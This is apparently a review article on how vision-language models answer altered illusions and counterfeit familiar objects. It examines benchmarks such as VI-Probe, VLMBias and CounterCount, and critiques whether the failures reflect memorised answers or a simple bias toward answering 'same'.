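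| Counterfeits | 14.3% (3 of 21) | 0% (0 of 17) | 100% |
| Plain controls for the counterfeits | 52.4% (11 of 21) | 11.8% (2 of 17) | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than people on the genuine figures, where people often misjudged the actual colours. On the counterfeits, it nearly always named the apparent feature correctly but got the actual one wrong. Neither model scored above 21.4%, even when shown a worked example or asked to evaluate its own reasoning in steps.

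The counterfeit rows count only figures for which the model got the genuine version completely right. This ensures the model could give the well-known answer, but it also favours figures on which the model tends to answer "the same" for whatever reason.

GPT-4o failed on 18 of 21 counterfeits and on 10 of the 21 matching controls, which had no inducers. The familiar look thus accounts for a net 8 of the 18 failures. Claude 3.5 failed on all 17 counterfeits but also on 15 of the 17 controls, so its counterfeit score is almost no evidence about the effect of famous figures. Shinozaki and colleagues drew the same distinction and limited their conclusion about prior knowledge to GPT-4o.

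They suggested that the models may tend to call things the same. That can't be the whole explanation for Claude 3.5, because on all 15 of those plain pictures it correctly chose which item *appeared* bigger, or otherwise different, and answered that there was no difference only when asked about the *actual* feature. The pictures had no inducers, so the model had no textbook account of the appearance to recall and very probably picked up the difference from the image.

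The wording of the prompt may explain these errors. The instructions for the actual feature told the model to guess it "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you", which implies that appearance and reality will differ. Results on plain pictures of equal items also suggest this explanation. In 5 of 28 cases for GPT-4o and 7 of 28 for Claude 3.5, the model correctly said the items were the same but then chose a wrong answer about how they looked. Neither model is current, and newer Claude models mostly avoided this mistake on Watanabe's plain shapes, where the question asked only which one looks larger.

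### Trap illusions

*IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with 1,051 images, but only a small part of it concerns counterfeits. It includes 164 classic illusions, 597 photographs of real scenes with misleading alignments, and 19 "trap illusions", which are classic illusions edited to have different physical properties. The researchers worried that leading models had learned the classic figures during training, so good scores on them were no longer strong evidence about the models' vision.

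GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models overall, correctly answered 76.5% of the true-or-false questions about the classic illusions and 50% of those about the traps. Two human evaluators averaged 91.3% on the illusions and 100% on the traps. The human score on traps is weak evidence because the evaluators saw a sample of 200 images, which would include only about four traps if it was proportional.

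The answer key makes the drop from 76.5% to 50% hard to interpret, although it looks like Ullman's effect. For the true-or-false questions, Zhang and colleagues labelled the trap images as containing an illusion. A model therefore lost a point for correctly rejecting the statement "There is a visual illusion in the image" and gained one for accepting it. Four smaller models that tended strongly to answer "true" to everything scored 52.6% on the traps, slightly above GPT-4o.

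The results are clearer on the description task, where the models had to state whether the image contained an illusion and explain why. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 by comparing it with a reference text. GPT-4o averaged 1.08 on the classic illusions and 0 on the traps. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.42 on the traps.

One trap is based on the Jastrow illusion, in which two identical curved shapes are placed one above the other and the lower one looks larger. In the edited version the lower shape really is larger, and according to the reference text there is no illusion. GPT-4o identified the image as the Jastrow illusion and described the shapes as the same size. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max also described them as equal. Gemini 1.5 Pro described the shapes as different, but still called the picture a geometric illusion in which two different shapes appear identical.

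## Reversed and graded illusions

An average score can hide the failure that altered illusions are meant to reveal. VLMBias, a 2025 benchmark by Vo and colleagues, includes an illusion task based on six figures (Müller-Lyer, Zöllner, Ebbinghaus, vertical-horizontal, Poggendorff and Ponzo). The task has equal numbers of original and modified pictures, each in three sizes, for a total of 396 images. Each modification reverses the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether two red circles are equal in size.

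Five leading models averaged 50.87% on the whole set, which is about chance. They averaged 23.74% on the modified figures alone, so they must have scored about 78% on the originals. The models gave the well-known answer about three quarters of the time whichever version they were shown, which means they weren't guessing. All five could also name each illusion and state the usual question and its answer.

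However, a preference for answering "equal" would produce the same two scores, which is why plain controls are needed.

### VI-Probe

Sun and colleagues built such controls into VI-Probe, the benchmark used in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* It covers 27 illusions: 11 of size or length, 7 of colour or brightness, and 9 of orientation. The team made 290 originals by varying features that shouldn't matter. They then altered the decisive property of each original at ten strengths, producing 2,900 altered figures, and removed the inducers from every image to make a plain version. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba.

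Each image comes with a question and its opposite, so a model's two answers should also be opposite. Polarity-flip consistency is the share of images for which they are. A model can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it says that two clearly different circles are the same size and then denies that they are different. GPT-5 was consistent on 92.32% of images and correct on 61.24%, so on 31.08% its answers were consistent but both wrong.

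Scoring by pairs penalises a model that says yes to everything, but not one that prefers "same", because that model's answers, yes to one question and no to the other, are consistent.

Sun and colleagues' illusion multiplier, R, compares the fall in accuracy on the illusions with the fall on the plain versions:

R = |originals − altered figures| / |plain originals − plain altered images|.

(They also add 0.001 to the denominator, so that it can't be zero.) For GPT-5,

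R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97.

Its accuracy therefore fell about twice as far when the inducers were present. The table gives percent accuracy for six of the models. An image counts as correct only if both answers were correct.

| Model | Originals | Altered figures | Plain originals | Plain altered images | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
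| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93 | 15.55 | 89.31 | 24.17 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues interpret a value well above 1 as "memory override", in which the remembered answer replaces what is in the image. They interpret a value near 1, such as Claude Opus 4.1's, as competition between perception and memory. All seven Qwen models scored below 1, which they attribute to weak visual processing.

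An R near 1 is doubtful evidence that a model answers from memory. A model that always answers "same" would score 100% on both kinds of original and 0% on both kinds of altered image, so its R would also be 1. Qwen3-VL-32B comes fairly close to this pattern, so its results can be explained without memory.

Opus 4.1 is different, because the inducers lowered its accuracy by about 21 points on the originals and about 22 on the altered figures. Recall should help on the originals, or at least do no harm, so a similar loss on both suggests that the inducers made the comparison harder. With the correction used in process dissociation, the estimated share of recall for Opus is about 1%.

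Sun and colleagues base the competition reading partly on how accuracy changed with the strength of the alteration. As the alteration grew stronger, Opus's accuracy on the altered figures rose from about 22% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed between 0 and 5%. The rise suggests that the alteration had some influence on Opus's answers, but it doesn't show that memory caused the remaining errors.

### Does memory override vision in GPT-5?

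GPT-5 missed almost half of the plain altered images, which contain no famous figure to recall, so memory override can't explain all of its errors. Its accuracy on these images also fell from about 70% to 25% as the change got stronger.

That drop is odd, since a larger difference should be easier to see. It would make sense if the scale ran from obvious differences to subtle ones, but the scale is not described in enough detail to tell. The supplement by Sun and colleagues defines the symbol for strength only as "perturbation strength" and gives no units. In the released dataset, *VI Probe*, the altered Müller-Lyer figures have strengths from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, leaving out 1.0. These look like ratios between the two lines. If so, 0.5 and 1.5 would be the largest changes, and 0.9 and 1.1 the smallest. The dataset's description doesn't confirm this, and the paper discusses strengths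 on a different scale that includes negative values.

A counterfeit should differ visibly from the original. Sun and colleagues asked people to judge some of the images and marked the strength at which the participants detected the change about 95% of the time. People presumably missed some of the weaker changes, but the accuracies in the table combine results from all ten strengths, so some of the models' errors may be on images that people would also get wrong.

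A preference for "same" explains another part of the result. For 25 of the 27 illusions, the correct answer about the original is that the items are equal, straight, parallel or aligned. Without inducers, 14 of the 15 models still did better on the originals than on the altered images. The models may have a habit of answering "same", or they may have missed small differences and answered "same" by default. Either way, this preference accounts for about half of GPT-5's fall, and the rest appeared only with the inducers.

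Results for single illusions give better evidence of recall than the pooled scores. These are the accuracies on the Müller-Lyer figure, in percent:

| Model | Originals | Altered figures | Plain equal lines | Plain unequal lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 94 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 32 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 94% of the plain unequal pairs as unequal, but only 1% of the unequal pairs with arrowheads. A general preference for "same" can't explain this. Neither can the distortion that people experience, because a model misled in that way would also have called the equal shafts unequal. Recall is the more natural explanation, although the arrowheads may instead have made the ends of the shafts harder to locate, with Sonnet answering "same" when in doubt. The evidence for recall is stronger here than for GPT-5,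 which missed almost half of the plain differences.

Sonnet's R across all 27 illusions was only 1.01, so this case was not visible in the pooled value. The inducers' effect varied widely by type of illusion. For illusions of length, the Anthropic models were 25.8 points less accurate on altered figures than on plain altered images, but for illusions of colour the gap was only 2.1 points.

Qwen3-VL-235B had the opposite result and judged the lines far better with arrowheads than without. Sun and colleagues suggest that it relies on the figure's geometry. Its success did not extend to the altered Ebbinghaus figures, on which it scored 0%, compared with 100% on the originals.

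Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% on the original Ebbinghaus illusions and 96% on the altered figures. Sun and colleagues take Haiku's better results on altered figures as a sign that it relies on the image more than on memory. But a model that called every pair of circles different would score 0% on the originals and 100% on the altered figures. Haiku didn't always answer "different", since it correctly judged 64% of the equal pairs shown without surrounding circles. The surrounding circles seem to have made it more likely to answer "different", as they do with people.

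Sun and colleagues also showed the models the inducers alone. When shown only the outer circles of the Ebbinghaus figure, GPT-5 always answered that the two missing central circles were the same size. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 can answer from the surroundings when there is nothing to compare, but weaker evidence about what it does when the central circles are present. The Claude and Qwen models never gave the well-known pair of answers to these images. The Müller-Lyer version of the test is less informative, because arrowheads without shafts still contain black lines, and a model could take the question to be about those.

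### Instructions and edited images

If memory is overriding vision, telling a model to ignore its memory might help. Sun and colleagues tested this on the 11 illusions of size by adding a prompt that told the models to disregard prior knowledge, consider both "equal" and "not equal", and rely only on what they could see.

| GPT-5, percent correct | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
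| Originals | 98.35 | 14.05 |
| Altered figures | 1.98 | 65.95 |
| Plain originals | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Plain altered images | 59.92 | 65.37 |

GPT-5 gained 64 points on the altered figures but lost 84 on the originals. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model can detect the differences when it stops relying on memory, but can't balance perception and memory.

A check on the scores casts doubt on the first half of that conclusion. Suppose a model ignores the sizes and answers "same" for a fixed share s of the images. It scores s on the originals and 1 − s on the altered figures, so the two scores total 100% for any s. If some of its paired answers are inconsistent, the total is lower. Only a total above 100% shows that the answers depend on the sizes.

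GPT-5's total on the illusions was 100.33% without the prompt and 80.00% with it, so its higher score on the altered figures is no evidence that it had begun to compare the sizes. It may only have switched its usual answer from "same" to "different". On the plain images, its total was about 160% without the prompt and 165% with it, so it did compare the sizes there, and the prompt had little effect.

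The prompt's wording may explain why the switch occurred only when the inducers were present. A model could interpret the phrase "direct visual perception" as meaning that the question is about how the figure looks. The textbook answer to that question is that the items look different, so GPT-5 may have switched from one remembered answer to another.

Drawing guides on the images didn't solve the problem either. When Sun and colleagues added alignment marks or measurement grids, 13 of the 15 models did better on the originals and 13 did worse on the altered figures. As with the prompt, this looks more like a shift in the preferred answer, this time towards "same", than better vision.

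The DataCV 2026 Challenge was a contest on this problem, based on VI-Probe. Entrants could use prompts and image tools, but they couldn't retrain a model or use code to measure the answer. The entry described in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* used Google's Gemini Flash models. Without tools, the models were nearly perfect on the originals and well below chance on the altered figures. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which almost every picture that looks like an illusion is one. That explanation is plausible, but these scores alone can't distinguish it from a general preference for answering "same".

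*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second. The entry used Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a test set of 630 images, scored 98.57% on the original figures and 82.38% on the altered ones. Its program identified the type of illusion from keywords in the question, then edited the image to weaken or remove the inducers, the parts of a figure that cause the illusion.

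In the Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the program deleted everything except the orange central circles, mirrored the left half of the picture and laid it over the right half. If the circles differed in size, this left a visible ring. The model was told in the prompt that a ring meant different sizes and was asked to judge accordingly.

This shows that Claude can use a clear visual cue, but the program had already done most of the comparison between the circles. For the Müller-Lyer figure, Zha and colleagues didn't alter the image and told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". That instruction sets a threshold for the answer but doesn't help the model see the lines.

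The editing did improve accuracy on the official test set, from 56.67% with simple edits to 73.10% with reference lines and highlighted regions. Specialised prompts and a majority vote over five answers then raised it to 90.48%. Zha and colleagues also compare their full system, which scored 98.41% on a small sample, with an unaided Claude, which scored 62.75%. They report a sample of 63 images, which matches their system's score (62 of 63). But Claude's score corresponds to 32 of 51, and all the other baseline scores are also multiples of 1/51, so the systems may not all have been tested on the same images.

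### The instruction ladder

GPT-5's reversal suggests that a model may have two textbook answers available, one about what is true and one about how the figure looks. Watanabe separated the two in a much larger experiment in October 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Watanabe wrote a program that drew 25 classic illusions in three conditions: the usual figure, a version with the inducers reversed, and a control with them removed or made ineffective. Each condition had four drawings with different colours, sizes and layouts, for a total of 300 new images. The models answered questions about every image at eight levels, which Watanabe calls the rungs of an instruction ladder. For the Müller-Lyer figure they were:

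| Rung | Question or added information |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false statement that one line is longer, then which looks longer |
| 0 | Which line looks longer |
| 1 | The same question, with a warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | Which line is actually longer |
| 3 | Which looks longer, after being told that this is an illusion |
| 4 | The same, with the kind of illusion |
| 5 | The same, with the name of the illusion |
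| 6 | Which looks longer, after being told that the lines are equal |

Three wordings of each prompt and 16 repetitions produced 115,200 answers per setting. Watanabe ran both models with extended thinking on and off, for a total of 460,800 answers.

| Setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers after the truth was stated | Real 10% differences judged correctly |
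|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 77% |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 100% |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 99% |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 100% |

Sonnet 5.5 was near-perfect on the physical fact and the 10% differences, but none of Watanabe's drawings combined working inducers with unequal items. The results therefore can't rule out a failure like the one GPT-5 showed on VI-Probe, where it did very well on the originals and failed only when "equal" became the wrong answer.

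The answers about appearance are more informative, because Watanabe measured whether they followed the inducers. For questions with two possible sides, such as which line looks longer, the measure is

D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side,

pooled over the usual and reversed figures. "Same" answers don't count. Suppose the illusion makes the top line look longer in 100 usual figures and the bottom line in 100 reversed ones. A model that always answers "top" names the illusion side in 100 of 200 cases, so D is 0.5. A model whose answers always follow the arrowheads gets 1.

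Sonnet's D for the Müller-Lyer figure was 1.00, with or without thinking. Across all the two-sided illusions, Sonnet with thinking averaged 0.81 on the neutral question and 0.85 after being told the truth. Haiku without thinking averaged 0.54 and 0.55, so its choice of side was nearly unrelated to the inducers, even though it gave many illusion answers.

A high D shows that the answer depends on the arrangement of the drawing, so the model isn't giving a fixed reply to a figure it recognises. It doesn't show that one line appears longer to the model in any sense. A model could detect which line has the inward-pointing arrowheads and use the learned fact that people see that line as longer. Watanabe accepts that the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

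Many illusions don't have two sides. The question for the Kanizsa figure is whether there is a triangle, and for the Ouchi pattern whether it seems to move. For these Watanabe used

Δ = share of illusion answers on the usual and reversed figures − share on the controls.

If a model reports the effect equally often with and without the features that cause it, Δ is 0. For the Hering figure, Sonnet with thinking turned off reported that the lines looked bent in all the illusion images and none of the controls, so Δ was 1.

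Sonnet's Δ was 0 or lower for four figures because it gave the illusion answer for the controls too. The figures were the Fraser spiral, the Ouchi pattern, the Kanizsa triangle and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, which people see as moving. With thinking on, Sonnet's Δ for the Kanizsa triangle was −0.45 on the neutral question, meaning it reported a triangle much more often in the control than in the real illusion. These controls are in effect counterfeits of the illusions. In a check before the main experiment, the illusion and its typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the reply, which also suggests that the models were recalling the answer.

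The rotating snakes, a pattern of coloured discs that seem to turn, produced both kinds of behaviour. In 92 to 100% of calls, the models said that the control rotated, although people see it as still. When Sonnet with thinking was asked which way the real illusion turned, it almost always gave the direction predicted by the order of light and dark segments (D = 0.99). Recognising the pattern seems to have been enough for Sonnet to report movement, but the direction it named depended on details of the drawing.

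After the models had been told the truth, Watanabe counted effects that depended on the inducers in 16 of the 25 illusions for Sonnet with thinking and 13 without, and in 14 for Haiku with thinking and 6 without. Watanabe took the direction of each illusion from earlier research on people and didn't test anyone on the new drawings, so some drawings may affect people less, or differently, than the scoring assumes.

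### An illusion that the models could not name

All of these figures are well known, so a model's training data may include people's descriptions of them. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* avoids this problem by using a figure that none of the tested models could name. The figure has a short slanted line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right edge. The line would hit the top dot if extended, but only 6 of 131 people chose that dot. People's average answer was 4.65 when counting from the top and 6.36 when counting from the bottom.

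Five VLMs did even worse, choosing the correct dot, which was the top one, in only 2 of 299 trials. The paper concludes that they share the human bias because all five erred in the same direction. But with the correct dot at the top, any wrong choice had to be too low. The paper acknowledges that future tests should place the correct dot near the middle.

The score used to compare models with people has a related problem. If Q₁ is the answer counted from the top and Q₂ the answer counted from the bottom, the index is

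[(Q₁ − 1) + (11 − Q₂)] / 2.

A correct observer answers 1 and 11 and scores 0. But a model that gives the same number k to both questions scores [(k − 1) + (11 − k)] / 2 = 5, for any k and whatever the picture shows. Three of the five models scored close to 5.

| | Average from the top | Average from the bottom | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
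| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

The two answers should add to 12 if they refer to the same dot. Sonnet's averages add to only 8.27, because it answered about 4 from either end. Gemini's and GPT-5.5's answers were more consistent, but both models erred by much more than people did. The experiment shows that models can fail badly on a figure they haven't memorised, but it gives little reason to think that they fail for the same reasons people do.

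At least in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the failure occurred even though the visual information was available. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's internal activations, on 68 similar drawings. Using the vectors passed to the language model, the probe identified the correct dot with an average error of 0.61 dots, while Qwen's own answers were off by 4 to 6 dots.

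The researchers also estimated which digit the language model favoured at each of its 64 layers. The correct "1" led in the middle layers, but answers centred on "5" replaced it near the end. The researchers interpret this as a late override of a correct judgement. This interpretation would be more convincing if the correct answer had varied, because a model might favour "1" in its middle layers for reasons unrelated to the slope of the line.

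Instructions had little effect on the final answer. Telling Qwen to ignore prior knowledge and use only the line's geometry changed its average from 5.45 to 5.20. The average came close to 1 only when the prompt stated the correct answer. A model with no memory of this illusion has no textbook answer to suppress, so the instruction's failure here is weak evidence about how well it would work on famous figures.

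## Familiar objects with one detail changed

The textbook answer for most classic illusions is "the same", so a model that simply prefers that answer can appear to be recalling it from the textbook. Counting questions avoid much of this problem. A model asked how many legs a five-legged dog has could give many wrong numbers, but the only one it would have learned for dogs is "four".

Vo and colleagues presented the VLMBias benchmark at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and built most of it on this idea. Apart from the illusions, it has six sets of pictures, with 332 different pictures in all. Each of these also comes in three sizes, which makes 996 images.

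### The pictures and the questions

The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to list 100 well-known animal species. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew a side view of each and then added one leg, with four attempts per animal. The researchers kept one good picture per species where they could, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. GPT-4o drew altered logos, such as an Audi badge with five rings, which the researchers put on pictures of cars and sports shoes. They generated the flags, chessboards and other abstract pictures with code.

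The team made the task harder by showing the logos on cars and shoes, where people usually see them, because in early trials some models could count the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on a white background.

Each picture had two counting questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." The questions didn't name the species or the brand, and they referred to the Nike logo as a "stylized curve", so a wrong answer couldn't come from a hint in the text.

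Vo and colleagues first checked that the models knew the originals by showing 66 unaltered pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from the first half of 2025. Every model identified every subject and gave the correct count each time, though it could have done so from memory alone.

### Results by subject

The table gives the five models' average accuracy and bias rate on each subject.

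| Subject | Change | Correct | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Logos | Extra stripes, rings or points | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
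| Illusions | Half altered, half original | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Average of the seven | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

Without the illusion task, the models were right 11.4% of the time and gave the well-known answer 80.1% of the time.

The models did worse on smaller details, scoring 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture. They did better on stars (11.79%) than on stripes (4.52%), perhaps because stripes touch each other.

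The errors were consistent. When the team ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times, the models gave their most common answer to a question 93% of the time, and their stated confidence averaged 91%.

The third question was directly about the familiar version, for instance "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for all the original pictures and 25.11% of the altered ones. For logos and flags, the question was whether the picture showed an Audi logo or the flag of a given country. The score is harder to interpret in these cases because many people would say yes to an Audi logo with an extra ring.

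The result of comparing two pictures is harder to dispute. The team showed each altered animal next to its original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" for only 11.76% of the pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Later models did better, but unevenly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, averaged 30.72% on the seven tasks, with 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animals. xAI's Grok 4 averaged 17.71%. GPT-5's scores for game boards and grids are both printed as 18.15%. That percentage is possible with the 336 answers about grids but not with the 168 about boards, so the board score is probably a copying error.

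### Could the image generators be at fault?

Image generators have priors too. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. If such an image got into the benchmark, a model that correctly counted four rings would be marked wrong.

The team replies that people inspected every generated picture and rejected any with the wrong number of legs or rings, or with a debatable count. Few pictures, then, probably lack the change. The added leg may still look unnatural, though, and a leg that merges with its neighbour could be easy to miss.

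Two other results make this explanation unlikely for most of the errors. The flags and game boards were drawn with code, so they contain no image-generator artifacts, yet the models failed on them about as badly. Moondream-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that locates each object it counts, answered 74.36% of the animal questions correctly, so the extra legs must be visible enough for a small model to find.

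### An expectation from the picture itself

In the patterned grids, the misleading answer comes from the rest of the image. In a 6 × 6 grid, for example, each cell on the edge contains one circle, each cell in the next ring contains two, and the four central cells contain three. The program then removes a circle from cell C3, and the question is how many circles C3 contains. The correct answer is two, but the pattern suggests three. Other grids used tally marks or had up to 12 rows and columns.

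The team invented these grids, so there was no existing answer to memorise. The models still gave the number that fitted the pattern 43.45% of the time, and these answers made up 56% of their errors. A model can form this expectation only after it has processed the image, so it isn't a prior in the usual sense.

However, the grids are weaker evidence of bias than the animals. The team left them out of the check on unaltered pictures, so we don't know how well the models read an ordinary cell. A model could also look at the wrong cell. In the example, a model that looked at the cell to the right of C3 would answer "three", and this would count as following the pattern.

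### Recall or poor counting

Most changes in VLMBias alter a number by one, which makes the bias rate ambiguous. A model that recalls that dogs have four legs answers "four", and so does a model that tries to count five legs and misses one. The chess pictures with a piece removed are less ambiguous. They show 31 pieces, so a model that overlooked one would answer 30, while a model that recalled the usual number would answer 32.

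Vo and colleagues tested the role of context by cutting animals and logos out of their surroundings and redrawing the abstract pictures without their familiar setting.

| Average of five models | With background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.05% | 38.14% |
| Well-known answer | 75.70% | 35.12% |
| Other wrong answer | 7.25% | 26.74% |

Removing the familiar setting raised accuracy by 21.09 points and made the well-known answer 40.58 points less common, so the setting clearly helps to trigger that answer. Only about half of the drop went to correct answers, and the rest went to other mistakes. The models were still wrong more often than right, so poor counting accounts for part of the original failure.

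Models that learned to count by pointing did much better. Moondream-2B and two versions of Molmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, can output the coordinates of each object they find. They averaged 36.02% across the seven tasks and 56.35% on animals. When the Molmo models used pointing on the animals, they scored 83% and 90%.

The Molmo models pointed more often when told to "count" something (63% of answers) than when asked "how many" there were (39%), and their accuracy was also higher (45% versus 29%). Pointing has limits, since Moondream also uses it but scored 1.79% on the game boards and 0% on the grids.

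### Names, instructions, reasoning and tools

Naming the subject made the models less accurate. When the team printed the name above the picture, such as "Adidas" over a shoe with four stripes, average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. Putting the name in the question lowered the average accuracy of o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 4.75 percentage points. More than half of that loss came from the chess pictures, where o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44.10% to 15.62%.

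Instructions improved accuracy only slightly. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised it by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Asking them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on the animals by 0.67 points.

The three models that reason before answering scored between 27% and 44% on chess pieces, compared with about 9% for the other two, but they had no such advantage on animals. Across the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues conclude that overthinking reduces accuracy, but the length of the reasoning was determined by the models, so the longest reasoning may simply have occurred on the questions that were hardest for them.

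In ChatGPT, o4-mini could write code to crop and enlarge an image, which raised its score on the largest version of each picture from 23.18% to 25.08%. It used these tools on only 29.66% of the questions. It averaged 51.59% on those, but it may have used the tools where they were most likely to help. On the animals, it was right only 8.33% of the time even with tools.

### CounterCount: small numbers and larger changes

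Some counts in VLMBias, such as the 20 lines on an altered Go board, would be difficult even without a prior expectation of the answer. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, first published May 2026) mostly uses small numbers and often changes them by more than one. The dataset has 554 pairs of pictures in 17 categories, with examples such as a rabbit with four ears, a car with six wheels and a Japanese flag with two red circles.

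Google's image generator Nano Banana drew both pictures in each pair, changing only the number of parts in the second. Using the same generator for both is a useful control, although only the second picture was edited. The researchers checked every pair by hand and regenerated any that failed. People counted the parts almost perfectly in both kinds of picture.

A typical question was "How many legs does this parrot have?" For a parrot with four legs, the four options were two, three, four and five, so they included both the correct count and the usual one.

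In the autumn 2026 revision, the team tested 16 models with their reasoning turned off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong answer for 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with the 33% expected if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

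A recalled answer is always the usual count, and 39.1% of the answers to altered pictures were the usual count, so recall can have decided at most that share. About four in five of the other 60.9% were correct. This is a much better result than VLMBias would suggest, and it fits the idea that these models can often count small numbers of things when they don't fall back on the usual count.

| Model | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
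|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 62.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | – | 64.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on normal pictures but did worse than average on altered ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, also scored below the best open models on the altered pictures.

Accuracy can depend a lot on how large the numbers are. On altered flags, models were right 78% of the time in CounterCount, compared with 9% in VLMBias. CounterCount tested newer models, but its task was also easier, since two red circles are easier to count than 14 stripes. At the other extreme, the models were right about only 20% of the altered insects, spiders and other crawling creatures, and gave the usual number for 73%.

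Removing a part misled the models more often than adding one. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of the pictures with something missing and 22–36% of those with something extra. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that models fill in the missing part from prior knowledge. That would be a sensible guess for some pictures. A cat with three visible legs could have a fourth hidden behind the others, and the question is how many legs the cat has, not how many are visible. The team made sure the edited area was fully visible, but a model might not use that information.

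### Changing the context and the cue

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias toward the usual answer by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8.

The gain is far smaller than the 21 points from removing the background in VLMBias, but a blurred picture still contains many clues, and a sharp wing or leg can be enough to identify a bird. The models in CounterCount also started from a much higher score.

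In another test, the prompt warned that some images were digitally altered and told the models to count only what they saw. This prompt had the same average effect as blurring and brought accuracy to 53.8%. Turning on reasoning in four of the open models raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.

Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", barely changed the scores. In VLMBias, naming the subject didn't change the animal scores either, although it lowered scores overall, mostly because of other subjects. A model that recognises a parrot in the picture probably gains little from being told that it is one.

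The two benchmarks also differ on the effect of model size. In VLMBias, the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models had a bias rate of 67.94%, compared with 52.56% for the smaller one, and two of Mistral's Pixtral models showed a similar difference. In CounterCount, larger models were less biased in every open family except Gemma 3. So larger models do not consistently rely more on their priors.

Inside the models, some of the information needed for a correct count is present even when the answer is wrong, as both teams found.

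### When the question contains the false statement

Three earlier sets of counterfeit pictures, PhD, VLind-Bench and ViLP, use a different kind of question. In an example from PhD, the picture shows a cat smaller than a mouse, and the question is "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" A model that answers yes may be recalling the animals' usual sizes, or it may be accepting what the question suggests, which is a problem with how it treats text. Vo and colleagues worded their own questions neutrally to separate these two explanations.

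A leading question can also make the task easier. "Does the car have square wheels?" directs the model to the wheels and mentions a possible change, while "How many legs does this animal have?" gives no sign that anything is unusual.

Only one of ViLP's two parts adds a misleading fact to the question, but the other part still has questions with disputable answers. For example, one picture shows a horse with humps, and the question is which animal in the image stores fat in its humps. It isn't obvious that such an animal is still a horse. Only 12 of ViLP's 300 questions involve counting.

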